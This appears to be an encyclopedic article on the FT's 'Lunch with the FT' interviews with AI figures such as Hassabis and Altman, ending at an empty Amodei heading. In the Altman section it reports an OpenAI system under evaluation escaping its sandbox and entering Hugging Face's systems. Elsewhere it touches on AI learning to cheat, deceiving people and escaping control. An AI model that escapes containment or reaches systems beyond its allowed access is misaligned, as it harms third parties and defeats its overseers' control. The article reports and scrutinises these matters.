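# Lunch with the FT and its interviews with AI lab leaders and researchers

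## The column, its rules and its AI guests

Lunch with the FT is a weekly interview that has run since 1994 in the weekend edition of the Financial Times, a London business newspaper. A journalist and one guest share a meal, usually in a restaurant, and the journalist writes about the conversation, the food and the bill in the first person. Most guests have been politicians, writers, performers and business leaders, but since 2015 they have also included people who run artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories or did the research those laboratories depend on. These guests talked about how fast AI would progress and how dangerous it might be, and enough time has passed to compare some of what they said with what happened.

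Max Wilkinson, a former editor of FT Weekend, came up with the idea for Lunch with the FT. According to *The six types of people you meet at Lunch with the FT* (Mance, 2024), he wanted to counter the advertising department's suggestion of a weekly interview sponsored by a car brand. *Autocrats Of The Talking Table*, Outlook India's review of a book of the collected interviews, attributes the car pitch to a public-relations man and treats the whole story as newsroom legend.

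The column's two rules are that the guest chooses the restaurant and the FT pays. Janine Gibson, the editor of FT Weekend, followed both in 2024 when the trade publication Press Gazette interviewed her over lunch in the column's style. Maher writes in *FT Weekend editor Janine Gibson* that she chose a Victorian chop house in Clerkenwell and put the £128.13 bill on her company card. Guests are less strict about the rules. Anna Wintour, the fashion editor, got the table at the Ritz herself and then ate nothing, which Gibson seems to have admired. The South African politician Julius Malema brought four companions and left the FT to pay for their food.

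By custom, guests also come alone and only once. The paper has made exceptions for couples such as Jimmy and Rosalynn Carter, and for a very few people who had, as Gibson put it, "a whole other act" after their first lunch. She named Henry Kissinger and Christine Lagarde. Because of the once-only custom, a guest who makes a forecast about AI in 2015 will probably never return to the column to explain how it turned out.

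The FT prints the menu and prices at the end of the column. Salmon, in *Food Inflation Datapoint of the Day*, called the bill the best part of the column and complained that the FT's website had left it out, so online readers never learned that the journalist's grilled salmon had cost £38.

Everything else is up to the journalist. Gibson advises mentioning the restaurant three times in the piece and the food twice, because readers complain if the food is missing. What the guest said has to fit around that. Khalaf (2022), in *Elon Musk*, gives some idea of how much is cut. Roula Khalaf, the editor of the FT, spent a couple of hours with Musk in Austin, and two hours of talk at ordinary speed comes to well over ten thousand words. The version republished by the NZ Herald has a little over two thousand, and well under half of those are Musk's. Khalaf chose which of his words to include and commented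 on his views. When Musk argues that people ought to die, she writes that he has a good point. She doubts that anyone will take up his plan for Taiwan. So a quote in the column is something the guest said that the writer chose to keep, and readers can't see what was left out.

### What lunch is supposed to do to people

Henry Mance, the FT's chief features writer, has the most developed theory of why the format works. He contrasts medieval kings, who ate in front of their subjects, with modern public figures, who appear mainly in rehearsed speeches and interviews. He argues that eating disrupts the rehearsed performance, writing that "no one can maintain a façade when fixated on a French fry." He also wants guests to stay long enough to return to an earlier answer and admit there was more to it. For a technical subject, this argument about time looks stronger, because a researcher's second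 thoughts about a forecast are valuable with or without a meal.

Gibson places more importance on drink. She told Maher that part of the column's charm comes from moments when people lose their inhibitions, and that the real threat to it is guests who have become too sensible to drink a glass of wine.

This evidence is all anecdotal, and it comes from people who produce the column, speaking in its anniversary year. But Gibson also told Maher, partly joking, that business lunches form bonds and that after one it would be "very hard for us to just stitch one another up in print." If a meal softens the guest, it presumably softens the journalist too, which matters when the guest runs a company whose claims need checking.

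Mance sorts the guests into six types: the star, the politician, the thinker, the executive, the maverick and the humble achiever, who never expected to be famous (someone who kept the Covid vaccines flowing, for example). Thinkers have a book to sell, arrive early and put very little off limits. Executives struggle to stop talking as if to shareholders, and Mance advises anyone who wants one to open up to wait until he has been sacked. The heads of AI laboratories fit this scheme badly, since several of them were research scientists before they were executives, and it is hard to predict which they will be like at lunch.

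Gibson, who makes much the same observation, is wary of serving chief executives and senior politicians as guests, because powerful people are limited in what they can say and people who speak too often have nothing new left. Her ideal guest has just left, or is about to leave, a very significant job, and preferably has had "three acts" to their career. A writer for the Columbia Journalism Review tested her advice by interviewing John Ridding, a long-serving FT executive who was about to leave. When asked why he had moved from the newsroom into management, Ridding avoided the business jargon the writer expected and admitted that he had sometimes struggled with hard news. This is a single, friendly case, so it is only limited evidence for her approach.

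The AI interviews are a better test of Gibson's claim. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei talked to the FT while running their companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Geoffrey Hinton talked to it after leaving Google and Yann LeCun as he was leaving Meta. If Gibson is right, Hinton and LeCun should have told the paper more that was new. Demis Hassabis is harder to place. When he was interviewed in 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind, he was still running the lab and so had things he couldn't say, but he had not yet spent a decade saying the rest elsewhere.

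Apart from the tiny number of guests, the trial's obvious weakness is that people who leave a big job often leave it for another one. Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*, notes that LeCun was leaving to form his own startup. Such a guest is free to be frank about his old employer but has every reason to promote his new idea, so he may do both at once.

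There is also a case for interviewing guests who can't speak freely. When the FT asked its readers and staff for their favourite lunches, the reporter Aiden Reiter chose the one with Mark Milley, the retired US military chief. Reiter liked it because Milley held back and the writing still let readers work out what he felt. On that view, a good enough writer can get something even from a serving chief executive, though the reader is then relying partly on the writer's interpretation.

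In an undated blog post titled *Lunch with the FT*, John Naughton described the column as a journalist taking "some grandee" out at the paper's expense and using the meal as cover for "a half-baked interview". His example was a lunch with the historian Paul Kennedy at an expensive fish restaurant off Jermyn Street. Naughton found the content banal and instead copied out the bill, which came to £169.88 and included two helpings of poached halibut.

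Mance offers a standard for judging Naughton's complaint, though he wasn't replying to it. He says the better test of a guest is whether readers can learn something, and that whether they like the guest is largely irrelevant. He thinks the column nearly always passes. One of his examples is Musk's remark about immortality, "How long would you have liked Stalin to live?", but that mostly teaches readers that Musk can produce a good line. It seems fair to ask more of guests who build AI, namely that they say something they haven't said elsewhere and that it be specific enough to turn out wrong.

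### Who has been to lunch

Two of the AI guests have no laboratory of their own in this story. One is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who had joined Google in 2012 as a director of engineering. He served breakfast in his San Francisco apartment in April 2015. The menu in Daniel (2015), in *Breakfast with the Financial Times*, lists berries, smoked mackerel and thirty pills, and gives the total as complimentary. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would reach human levels of intelligence by 2029. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, although the guests who use the term define it differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

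Kurzweil regarded AI as a tool that would enhance people, first from their pockets and later from inside their bodies, and he disliked films that show it as an alien invasion. His most useful forecast was a modest one about search. He wanted a system that could answer a question about, say, an instant bond with a stranger at a party the way someone who had read the psychology literature would, with citations and a summary. Chatbots now do this every day using large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

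Daniel countered Kurzweil's optimism by quoting Elon Musk, who had called AI "our biggest existential threat". Musk was the guest in October 2022. His interview is disappointing on AI, given that he had helped found OpenAI and ChatGPT was less than two months from release. The printed conversation covers Mars, Twitter, Taiwan and the birth rate. It comes closest to AI on the drive to the airport, when Khalaf notices that the Tesla is steering itself and puts on her seatbelt. It is unclear whether AI didn't come up or Khalaf left it out.

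It is less certain that Ted Chiang and Meredith Whittaker were guests of the column. Murgia (2023), in *Sci-fi writer Ted Chiang*, interviewed Chiang for the FT about the limits of AI. Grimmett, a blogger who copied out parts of the conversation, records his view that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for the field. Whittaker, of the messaging service Signal, spoke to the paper in September 2024, in an interview that a MetaFilter user, Smedly, Butlerian jihadi (2024), recommended in *Qui bono?*. Both headlines are a name followed by a quotation, like the FT's headline for Musk, but newspapers use that form for many kinds of interview. Chiang and Whittaker are left off the list for now because neither the extracts nor the summaries mention the column or a meal.

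The evidence for LeCun and Hinton is better. *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* opens with Heikkilä arriving at a Michelin-starred restaurant in Paris, where LeCun is waiting. Fortune dates Hinton's FT interview to September 2025, and Red Hot Cyber's *Geoffrey Hinton's shocking revelations* (2025) describes it as a conversation over lunch. No further AI guest from 2026 has been found.

Mance says that the past twenty years of lunches are online, which covers every AI guest. But the FT charges for access, and several of the interviews are easiest to read in syndicated copies, which other outlets republish under FT copyright with small changes. The NZ Herald kept Musk's menu and bill ($198.37, which his security chief had settled before Khalaf could) and added his fortune in New Zealand dollars. Ars Technica, a technology site, ran the LeCun interview under the label "Conversations", so its readers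 might not realise that it came from a column about lunch. Unofficial reposts need more care. One copy of the Kurzweil breakfast misspells the salmon and gives the column's first year as 1995, a year later than the FT's own anniversary implies. The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil in the Press* confirms the date of that breakfast as 10 April 2015.

Interviews over breakfast or dinner also count as Lunches. Musk's dinner is in the paper's second book of collected interviews, Penguin's *Lunch with the FT* (2023), and an FT reader listed Kurzweil's breakfast among her favourite lunches. The list below may well be incomplete, and Amodei belongs on it if his interview ran as a Lunch.

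| Date | Guest | Role at the time | Interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Demis Hassabis | Head of DeepMind, by then part of Google | Murad Ahmed |
| April 2015 | Ray Kurzweil | Director of engineering at Google | Caroline Daniel |
| October 2022 | Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX | Roula Khalaf |
| May 2025 | Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Roula Khalaf |
| September 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | Retired from Google | Cristina Criddle |
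| January 2026 | Yann LeCun | Leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist | Melissa Heikkilä |

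## Demis Hassabis in 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind

In January 2015 Demis Hassabis was 38 and ran DeepMind, a London AI company of about 100 people that Google had bought a year earlier for £400m. Murad Ahmed, the FT's European technology correspondent, met him for *Lunch with the FT* at Hakkasan Hanway Place, a basement Cantonese restaurant in central London. Hassabis knew it well because he had taken Google's executives there during the sale talks. Before they ordered food, Ahmed asked whether Hassabis's work would lead to human extinction. The FT later asked Sam Altman a similar question.

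Hassabis's answer was mostly about timing. He said the danger was "very, very far in the future" from what DeepMind was doing, "which is playing Pong on Atari". Over the next "four, five, 10 years" researchers would learn a lot more about what these systems do, what they compute internally and "how to specify the right goals". For the moment, the fears were "science fiction stories". He didn't say the fears were mistaken, and he added that AI would be hugely powerful, which was why he worked on it. His answer is reassuring only if researchers learn how to specify the right goals before dangerous systems arrive. He gave no date for those systems, and Ahmed didn't ask what would happen if they came first.

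Ahmed asked instead whether it was too soon to worry about fighting a sentient robot army. Hassabis replied that DeepMind's research programme did not include an item called "program consciousness". The question was easy to answer, but it was the wrong one, because a system doesn't have to be conscious to do harm. Ahmed's own article contains a better example. In a talk on YouTube, Hassabis describes a program that learned a boxing game, cornered its opponent and pummelled it. He tells a laughing audience that the program "ruthlessly exploits the weakness in the system it has found". The program had found a good way to score points and felt nothing about its opponent. Ahmed uses the story to suggest robots turning on people, but it is a small example of the goals problem that Hassabis had just mentioned.

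Shortly before the lunch, in a 2014 interview with MIT Technology Review, Hassabis laughed that DeepMind was "still playing Atari games currently" but said it was "on the first rungs", according to 9to5Google. The magazine took his plan for an ethics board as a strong sign that he expected swift progress.

### From Pong to general intelligence

Hassabis told Ahmed that there might well be unique things about humans, but he doubted that intelligence was one of them: "With the brain, there isn't anything non-computable." A process is computable if a machine following fixed rules could carry it out, given enough time and memory. If all human thinking is computable, some program could do it. Ahmed stretches the claim to cover imagination, creativity and "even consciousness", which is more than the quotation supports. A person could also accept the claim and still expect AGI to be five hundred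 years away, because the program could be very hard to find. Hassabis hasn't changed his mind. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google colleague, he calls the brain "a biological approximation to a Turing machine", the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s.

Hassabis also wanted "general" systems that would take "unstructured" information from their surroundings and make their own decisions and predictions. As a Cambridge student in the 1990s, he had disliked the teaching on "narrow" AI, in which, as Ahmed explains it, programmers label data so that a computer can make sense of it. During one lecture he told his friends, slightly too loudly, that the lecturer was brainwashing them, and he ended up walking out. Ahmed's explanation conflates labelling, which is a way of teaching a system, with narrowness, which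 is a limit on how many things it can do. A program that teaches itself chess without labels, for example, is still narrow.

DeepMind's evidence for general learning was the Atari program, DQN. It received the score and the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, but was not told where the ball was or how fast it was moving. For each picture, a neural network estimated how many points each joystick movement would eventually bring. The program usually chose the movement with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one. It then corrected its estimate using the points it got and its own estimate for the next picture. Over many games, this raised the estimates for earlier movements that had led to points.

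In a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduces, Hassabis recalled that for what felt like six months, though it may have been two, the program jerked the bat around and lost at Pong 21–0. DeepMind's first couple of million dollars was running out. Then the program won a point, possibly by luck, and before long it was winning games.

The same method learned to play Space Invaders and boxing, so it was a reasonable candidate for a first step towards general AI. But most of what people want from a machine doesn't come with a score, as games do, so somebody has to decide what counts as success.

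### Why he sold, and what he asked for

Hassabis told Ahmed that he hadn't planned to sell. He had wanted "to build a Google ourselves", but realised that he probably couldn't build AI and a multibillion-dollar company at once, and he cared more about the research. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, pointed out that he had already spent 15 years building Google and offered to let Hassabis use it, and Hassabis "didn't have a good argument against that".

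Ahmed adds that DeepMind had plenty of money in the bank, including funding from Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. Sebastian Mallaby gives a different account in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 biography of Hassabis. According to a LessWrong *Book review*, Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012, and DeepMind was under uncomfortable financial pressure by the time it sold. Hassabis disliked fundraising, and he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. He turned down a higher offer from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. His choice of Google fits what he told Ahmed about caring most for the research, but the financial pressure makes the sale look much less voluntary.

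He also said he had pushed for safeguards to keep DeepMind "semi-autonomous". The company would stay in London and was creating an ethics board to govern how its technology could be used. He was interviewing philosophers and other experts for the board but wouldn't name them, which is the sort of thing Gibson complains about in serving executives. In his one sentence on military uses, Ahmed writes that the board would, "for example, rule out any military uses".

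Ahmed then asked the best question of the lunch. Since Hassabis ultimately reported to Google's executives, wouldn't he have had better control of his creation if DeepMind had stayed independent? Hassabis replied with the story about Page. The story explains why he sold, but not who would win if DeepMind and Google disagreed. Ahmed moved on to what Google would gain from the deal, from better search results to brains for its robots.

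### The portrait

Ahmed plainly admired Hassabis, who was a chess master by 13, co-designed the video game Theme Park as a teenager, founded a games company, and then became a neuroscientist with a PhD on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and imagining the future. The organisers of a games championship had called him "probably the best games player in history". When Hassabis struggled to say what he needed to lead a team of brilliant researchers, Ahmed suggested "unimpeachable" credentials, and Hassabis gratefully accepted the word.

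The food did little to loosen Hassabis up. He and Ahmed drank jasmine tea at a Michelin-starred restaurant, where Hassabis complained that eating was a waste of time and said he wouldn't mind swallowing tubes of paste instead. He left more dim sum on the plate than Ahmed, who was leaving some out of politeness. His most revealing answer came over the soup, when Ahmed asked whether the whole project was an attempt to understand his own exceptional mind. Hassabis said that a thoughtful child trained at chess from the age of four to 13 can't help thinking hard about what his brain is doing. He added that life is more like poker than chess, because things happen that nobody can plan for, and that DeepMind wanted to build something that could "expect the unexpected gracefully".

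All this makes the profile likeable, but it also affects how the safeguards come across, because readers finish the article trusting Hassabis and knowing almost nothing about the board. Hassabis says of the technology, "I don't want it to be neutral. I want it to be good." Ahmed finds him convincing when he says that being rich is of little concern to him (the sale reportedly brought him about £80m).

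### What became of the safeguards

In 2016 Hassabis was still saying that the board members' names would probably come out soon. Google doesn't appear to have published them. The LessWrong review describes a meeting of a DeepMind safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting and then, in Mallaby's telling, "used what they had heard to double-cross him" by backing a rival laboratory, OpenAI. If this was the board Hassabis had described to Ahmed, it did little to govern DeepMind and helped start a competitor.

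The military exclusion lasted longer. Google had pledged it to Hassabis when he sold DeepMind, according to Perrigo (2025) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, so it didn't depend on the board alone. In 2018 Google went further and published a list of things it would not do with AI, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms", according to DatacenterDynamics. Google removed those exclusions in February 2025. The blog post defending the new principles, which Hassabis co-signed, included the line "democracies should lead in AI development" (Fortune, 2025).

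Two months later Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI, a question Ahmed had had no reason to ask in 2015. "No, I don't think so," he said. He argued that the world had become more dangerous, that models anyone could download had made much of the technology available to everybody, and that helping with cyber defence and biosecurity was arguably a moral duty. These are serious arguments for changing a policy. But Hassabis also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. That is hard to reconcile with what he told the FT, because Google had replaced a ban on all military use, which exists so that nobody has to weigh each case, with case-by-case decisions.

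On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on the use of AI on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, opposed the deal internally and then left. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis still insists the principles "haven't changed". One section of the essay is headed "Building a world-reshaping technology on personal trust", a criticism that could also apply to the 2015 profile. The research engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned in October. Biddle stresses in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) that she left over current military contracts and not over speculative fears of an AI apocalypse, which was the subject of the opening question to Hassabis at Hakkasan.

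DeepMind's autonomy has also shrunk since 2015. Kamal Ahmed (2026) reports in *Forget the chatbot wars* that Hassabis was still defending its London base in April 2026, telling an audience there that the people making AI "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S." In August he gave up the title of chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. His successor in daily charge, Koray Kavukcuoglu, works in California and, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports to Google's chief executive. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) anonymously that Google was absorbing the lab, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google says Hassabis's role has expanded.

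### Ten years later

At the end of the lunch, Ahmed asked how long general AI would take. Hassabis gave no estimate, and Ahmed did not press him for one. Hassabis talked instead about systems that reconfigure themselves and joked, charmingly, that the conversation was changing synapses in both their brains.

Hassabis has since given several timelines for AGI. In April 2025 he told Perrigo that it was perhaps five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. In early 2026 he said five to ten years at the earliest, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. At Stanford that June he put it at about 2030, give or take a year. By October he was saying two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The latest date in his range had moved from 2035 to 2029 in 18 months.

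Hassabis seems to have shortened his AGI forecast without loosening his definition. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and his test is whether an AI that knew only what Einstein knew could come up with general relativity. At Stanford, he said he changed his forecast because AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, had become genuinely useful that year, and several things he had thought further off were coming together. He has also suggested that other people's short forecasts may have something to do with raising money. Google has products to sell too, though for years his forecasts were longer than his rivals'.

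Some of what he expected in 2015 has happened. He promised "incredible advances for humanity", and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind gave away predictions for about 200 million proteins, and he says three million researchers use them. He also said Google would build DeepMind's technology into its products, and it has. General systems did learn from unstructured information, but the largest step came by a route he hadn't expected. He told the Stanford audience that probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well AI could learn language from the internet, without having to act in the world as the Atari program did when it learned Pong.

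Hassabis expected researchers to know much more within ten years about how to specify the right goals, and this was the expectation that mattered most for Ahmed's opening question. They did work on the problem. Fortune (2017) describes DeepMind testing AI programs in simple grid-based games to see whether they would learn to cheat. But when Perrigo asked in April 2025, just over ten years after the lunch, whether AI systems were likely to deceive people and escape their control, Hassabis said that "we don't know enough about it yet to actually quantify the risk". He thought control might prove easier than the pessimists feared, but still called it an extremely difficult challenge. A year later, at Stanford, he said that progress was running ahead of understanding, the reverse of the order his 2015 answer relied on.

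Hassabis now says that he was already very worried ten or 15 years ago about companies racing one another, but that worry does not appear in the FT interview. He did tell Ahmed that he wanted an "Apollo programme" for AI, staffed by some of the greatest minds on earth. That resembles the plan he described at Stanford, where he said he would have liked to build AGI in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory, with scientists checking each step, even if it took perhaps ten years longer. Apollo was itself part of a race, which makes it an odd model for somebody worried about races. Perhaps he thought in 2015 that a newspaper lunch was the wrong place to discuss rivals, or perhaps he remembers the worry as larger than it was.

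His public tone has changed. In July 2026 he called for urgent action during the "precious window before AGI arrives", in the words of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. He wants governments involved, because a laboratory that takes longer to make a model safe loses ground to one that doesn't. But he is wary of laws that go out of date, and a Chinese report of his October interview, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), reports him saying that the wrong regulation is worse than none. At Stanford he admitted that leading scientists couldn't agree even on a short list of the checks they need, though his latest forecast puts AGI only two or three years away.

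## Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, interviewed while running their companies

Hassabis had lunch with the FT in January 2015. Later that year, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit with the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. By May 2025, when Roula Khalaf visited Altman at his farm in the Napa Valley, OpenAI had a valuation of more than $250bn, and he liked to say that a tenth of the world used ChatGPT. As a 40-year-old chief executive, he was the sort of guest Gibson is wary of.

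Khalaf arrived nearly an hour early. She and Altman talked for more than two hours, first outside by a grapevine and then indoors on a sofa, until Altman's husband came in with their baby son. The syndicated version, The Irish Times' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2025), mentions the tea but omits the pasta Altman cooked for lunch. The way he cooked it seems to have attracted more attention than anything he said.

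On 11 April, four weeks before the interview came out, Altman had answered many of the same questions on stage from Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conferences. The Singju Post published a full transcript, so readers can check what Altman told Khalaf that he hadn't told Anderson.

### Models, agents and a personal AI

OpenAI had just released o3, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. "People are saying like, this is . . . genius-level intelligence," Altman told Khalaf. The headline presented this as his own opinion, which is slightly unfair, although he later said he didn't think he was smarter than o3 and felt "completely unbothered" about it.

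He had been more modest and more informative at TED. He told Anderson that ChatGPT was still "embarrassingly bad" at a lot of things. It couldn't keep learning or get better at something it was weak at, and nobody could give it a task from their job and expect it to click around the internet, call someone and finish the work. OpenAI released o3 a few days later, but it didn't remove those limits. Readers can check a list of missing abilities against later models, whereas "genius-level" is too vague to be proved wrong. The phrase also left Altman few stronger words for later systems. By September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, sooner than he expected, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

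Khalaf also seems to have mixed up two models. She writes that users flooded the internet with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli as soon as o3 came out. But the new image generator was part of GPT-4o, as Altman had explained to Anderson.

Altman described o3 as an important step towards agents. He gave no date for them in the published interview with Khalaf. At TED he had predicted that within months agents would change software development as much as AI had in the previous two years.

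Khalaf also asked how much the race between AI companies mattered, since DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had built a strong model on a limited budget. If many companies can make equally good models, the models become commodities and nobody earns much from them. Altman replied that this would happen to most models but not to frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. He had told Anderson something similar, but added that models were already good enough for most of what most people wanted. If so, having the best model is less of an advantage than it sounds, and OpenAI needs another way to keep its customers.

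Altman's idea for the ChatGPT subscription was the main business news in the interview. It would become a personal AI that learned about its owner over a lifetime, held the owner's data and logged in to other companies' services. Anderson had heard about the lifetime of memory but not about the logins. Altman called it "a very cool platform to offer". Khalaf doesn't mention that customers would also find it hard to leave, because switching to a rival would mean giving up years of accumulated history.

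### Extinction, holding back and new best friends

In May 2023 Altman had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Hinton and Amodei signed it too. The statement didn't cover how likely extinction was, how it might happen or what anybody should do, which is partly why so many people who disagreed about those things could sign it.

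When Khalaf reminded him of the statement, Altman insisted that he hadn't changed his mind and added that it might sometimes be necessary to hold back. Hassabis could say in 2015 that the danger was very far off. Altman didn't say that, but he was no more specific than Hassabis about what would make him stop or who would decide.

In 2023 Altman proposed to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI projects. At TED he told Anderson that he had since learned more about how government works and no longer thought this was "quite the right policy proposal". He now wanted outside testing of very advanced models, perhaps under rules the companies drew up themselves. Readers of the FT interview alone learn that Altman still worries about extinction, but not that he had dropped his best-known proposal for preventing it.

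He told Khalaf that the public should help to decide the limits, with OpenAI learning the "preferences of humanity" from its users. He had also made this argument at TED, where Anderson suggested a summit to agree on safety lines and Altman said he preferred asking hundreds of millions of users to holding "small elite summits". His example was OpenAI's image generator, which had become more permissive because users disliked the old restrictions and the company couldn't point to real harm. The method seems reasonable for offensive pictures, but it is much less suited to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single bad user could do the harm and the victims needn't be users.

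Khalaf did get something new from Altman on emotional dependence. At TED, just after ChatGPT gained a memory of its users' past conversations, he had cheerfully called the result a companion and an "extension of yourself". A few weeks later he told Khalaf that some users were becoming too attached to it, calling it "my new best friend" and insisting that OpenAI never delete it. He had "no doubt" that society would work it out, but he could imagine it going badly wrong. This is the most candid thing he says about risk, because it concerns a product people were already using. It also counts against his plan for a personal AI, which would give people far more to become attached to.

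### Why trust him?

Khalaf asked Altman why society should let a handful of AI leaders decide the shape of the future. Altman said the people developing the technology were "committed to meeting the gravity of the moment with responsible technology". Khalaf calls this "a response unlikely to convince", which seems fair, since the question was why anyone should rely on such commitments.

Anderson had asked a tougher version. He had told one of OpenAI's own models to write the most penetrating question he could put to Altman. The question was who had given Altman the moral authority to reshape humanity's destiny, and how he was accountable if he was wrong. Altman first asked Anderson how he would answer it. Altman then conceded that some of the criticism of him was probably true and pointed to OpenAI's record of safely putting capable AI into many people's hands, but he never explained how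 he was accountable.

Amodei gave a better answer to much the same question in November 2025, on the American television programme 60 Minutes. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he said a few AI leaders, himself included, should not be in charge of the technology's future, and that governments should regulate it more heavily. His answer doesn't make him accountable either, but he acknowledged the problem and proposed that governments deal with it.

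In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, whose job was to hold Altman to account, fired him. One member later accused him of misrepresenting information and in some cases lying to the board. He was back within days, after nearly all the employees threatened to resign and Microsoft offered to hire him and his team. Khalaf asked what he had learned, and mentioned the criticism that he tells people what they want to hear. "All he will admit to", she writes, is that he prefers to avoid conflict and had to learn quickly how to run a complex company. He called the episode "very painful and very embarrassing" and complained of having to clean up the mess, meaning customers and investors who wondered whether they could depend on OpenAI. In the Irish Times text he doesn't respond to the accusation of lying, and it isn't clear whether Khalaf put it to him directly.

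Khalaf is much more sceptical of her guest than Ahmed was of Hassabis. She writes that Altman "gushes" about o3, and near the end that he is "predictably, too enthralled by his AI creation to feel menace". But she expresses most of her doubt in the narration, where he can't reply. After his unconvincing answer on trust, the article moves on to whether AI development should slow down. She may have pressed him during their two hours together and left that exchange out.

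Khalaf also had a conflict of interest, which she disclosed: OpenAI was paying the newspaper she edits. In a passage on paying artists whose work trains AI, she notes in brackets that OpenAI "has done licensing deals with publishers, including the FT". The FT said when it announced the deal in April 2024 that ChatGPT would be able to show users attributed summaries and quotations from its journalism. Nothing in the interview looks like a favour to OpenAI, but readers could easily miss a disclosure in brackets halfway through, and Khalaf doesn't indicate how much the deal is worth.

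### Agents that talk to one another

Late in the conversation, Khalaf said that the prospect of AI agents communicating with each other without human instruction alarmed her more than people becoming attached to a chatbot. Altman instead imagined a system so good and so trusted that it would in effect control what people did, and Khalaf thought he had alarmed himself. His worry is serious, but he did not address hers.

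The question of what an AI might do without human instruction became pressing in July 2026, when an OpenAI system being evaluated escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The system got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and then returned an answer, according to Fortune. Altman told the magazine in September that the incident was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

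The incident weakens an argument Altman had made at TED. He told Anderson that agents were "the most interesting and consequential safety challenge we have yet faced", but that "a good product is a safe product", because nobody will use an agent that might empty their bank account. That gives OpenAI a reason to protect its customers, but Hugging Face was affected by somebody else's test, so customers' caution could not have protected it. Users also could not have helped set the limits, as Altman had hoped, because the system was being tested, not serving the public.

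Altman did eventually hold back. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a repost of a Fortune newsletter, reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks and tightened security after the attack. By September Altman had added a condition to his vague remark to Khalaf. He told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless the company could make a credible case that people could control and monitor it and that it followed human intentions. This improves on his position in May 2025 because it covers training as well as release and puts the burden of proof on the company. But the pause followed a break-in, and the condition depends on who judges the case. Altman also wanted common standards for all the laboratories and cooperation between the US and China on safety rules. Negotiating those would probably require a few small elite summits.

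### The olive oil

The FT published a video of Altman cooking to go with the interview. FT Alphaville, the paper's irreverent finance blog, watched 22 seconds of it repeatedly and wrote *Three things we learned about Sam Altman by scoping his kitchen*. Altman uses Graza, a fashionable Spanish olive oil sold in two versions, Sizzle for cooking and the more expensive Drizzle for finishing dishes. He fried with Drizzle, at $21 for half a litre, although a bottle of Sizzle stood next to it. The blog called this "an offence to horticulture" because heat destroys the flavours that make Drizzle more expensive. It also mocked his coffee machine and his knife, and suggested that if he ran OpenAI the way he ran his kitchen, insolvency was a realistic threat.

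The joke spread to the technology news site TechCrunch, which ran a story on it on 12 May. *Sam Altman apparently does not respect olive oil* (Silberling, 2025) compared the wasted oil to wasted venture capital and noted that OpenAI had reportedly lost about $5bn the previous year. It doesn't mention extinction, holding back or agents. The blogger Reece quoted Khalaf's line about a man convinced of his own destiny and remarked that most people were upset about the oil instead.

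Nobody seems to have counted the coverage, so this comparison relies on a blogger's impression, but no comparable news story about Altman's remarks on risk has turned up. That is partly because readers are frivolous, but also because he had made most of those remarks at TED a month earlier, while the detail about the oil was new.

Alphaville's post also criticizes OpenAI more bluntly than Khalaf did. It says investors have to believe both that OpenAI is the most responsible guardian of a dangerous technology and that the urgency of the race "frees it from all obligation to act responsibly". Silberling repeated the joke about money but left out this criticism.

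### Dario Amodei in April 2026

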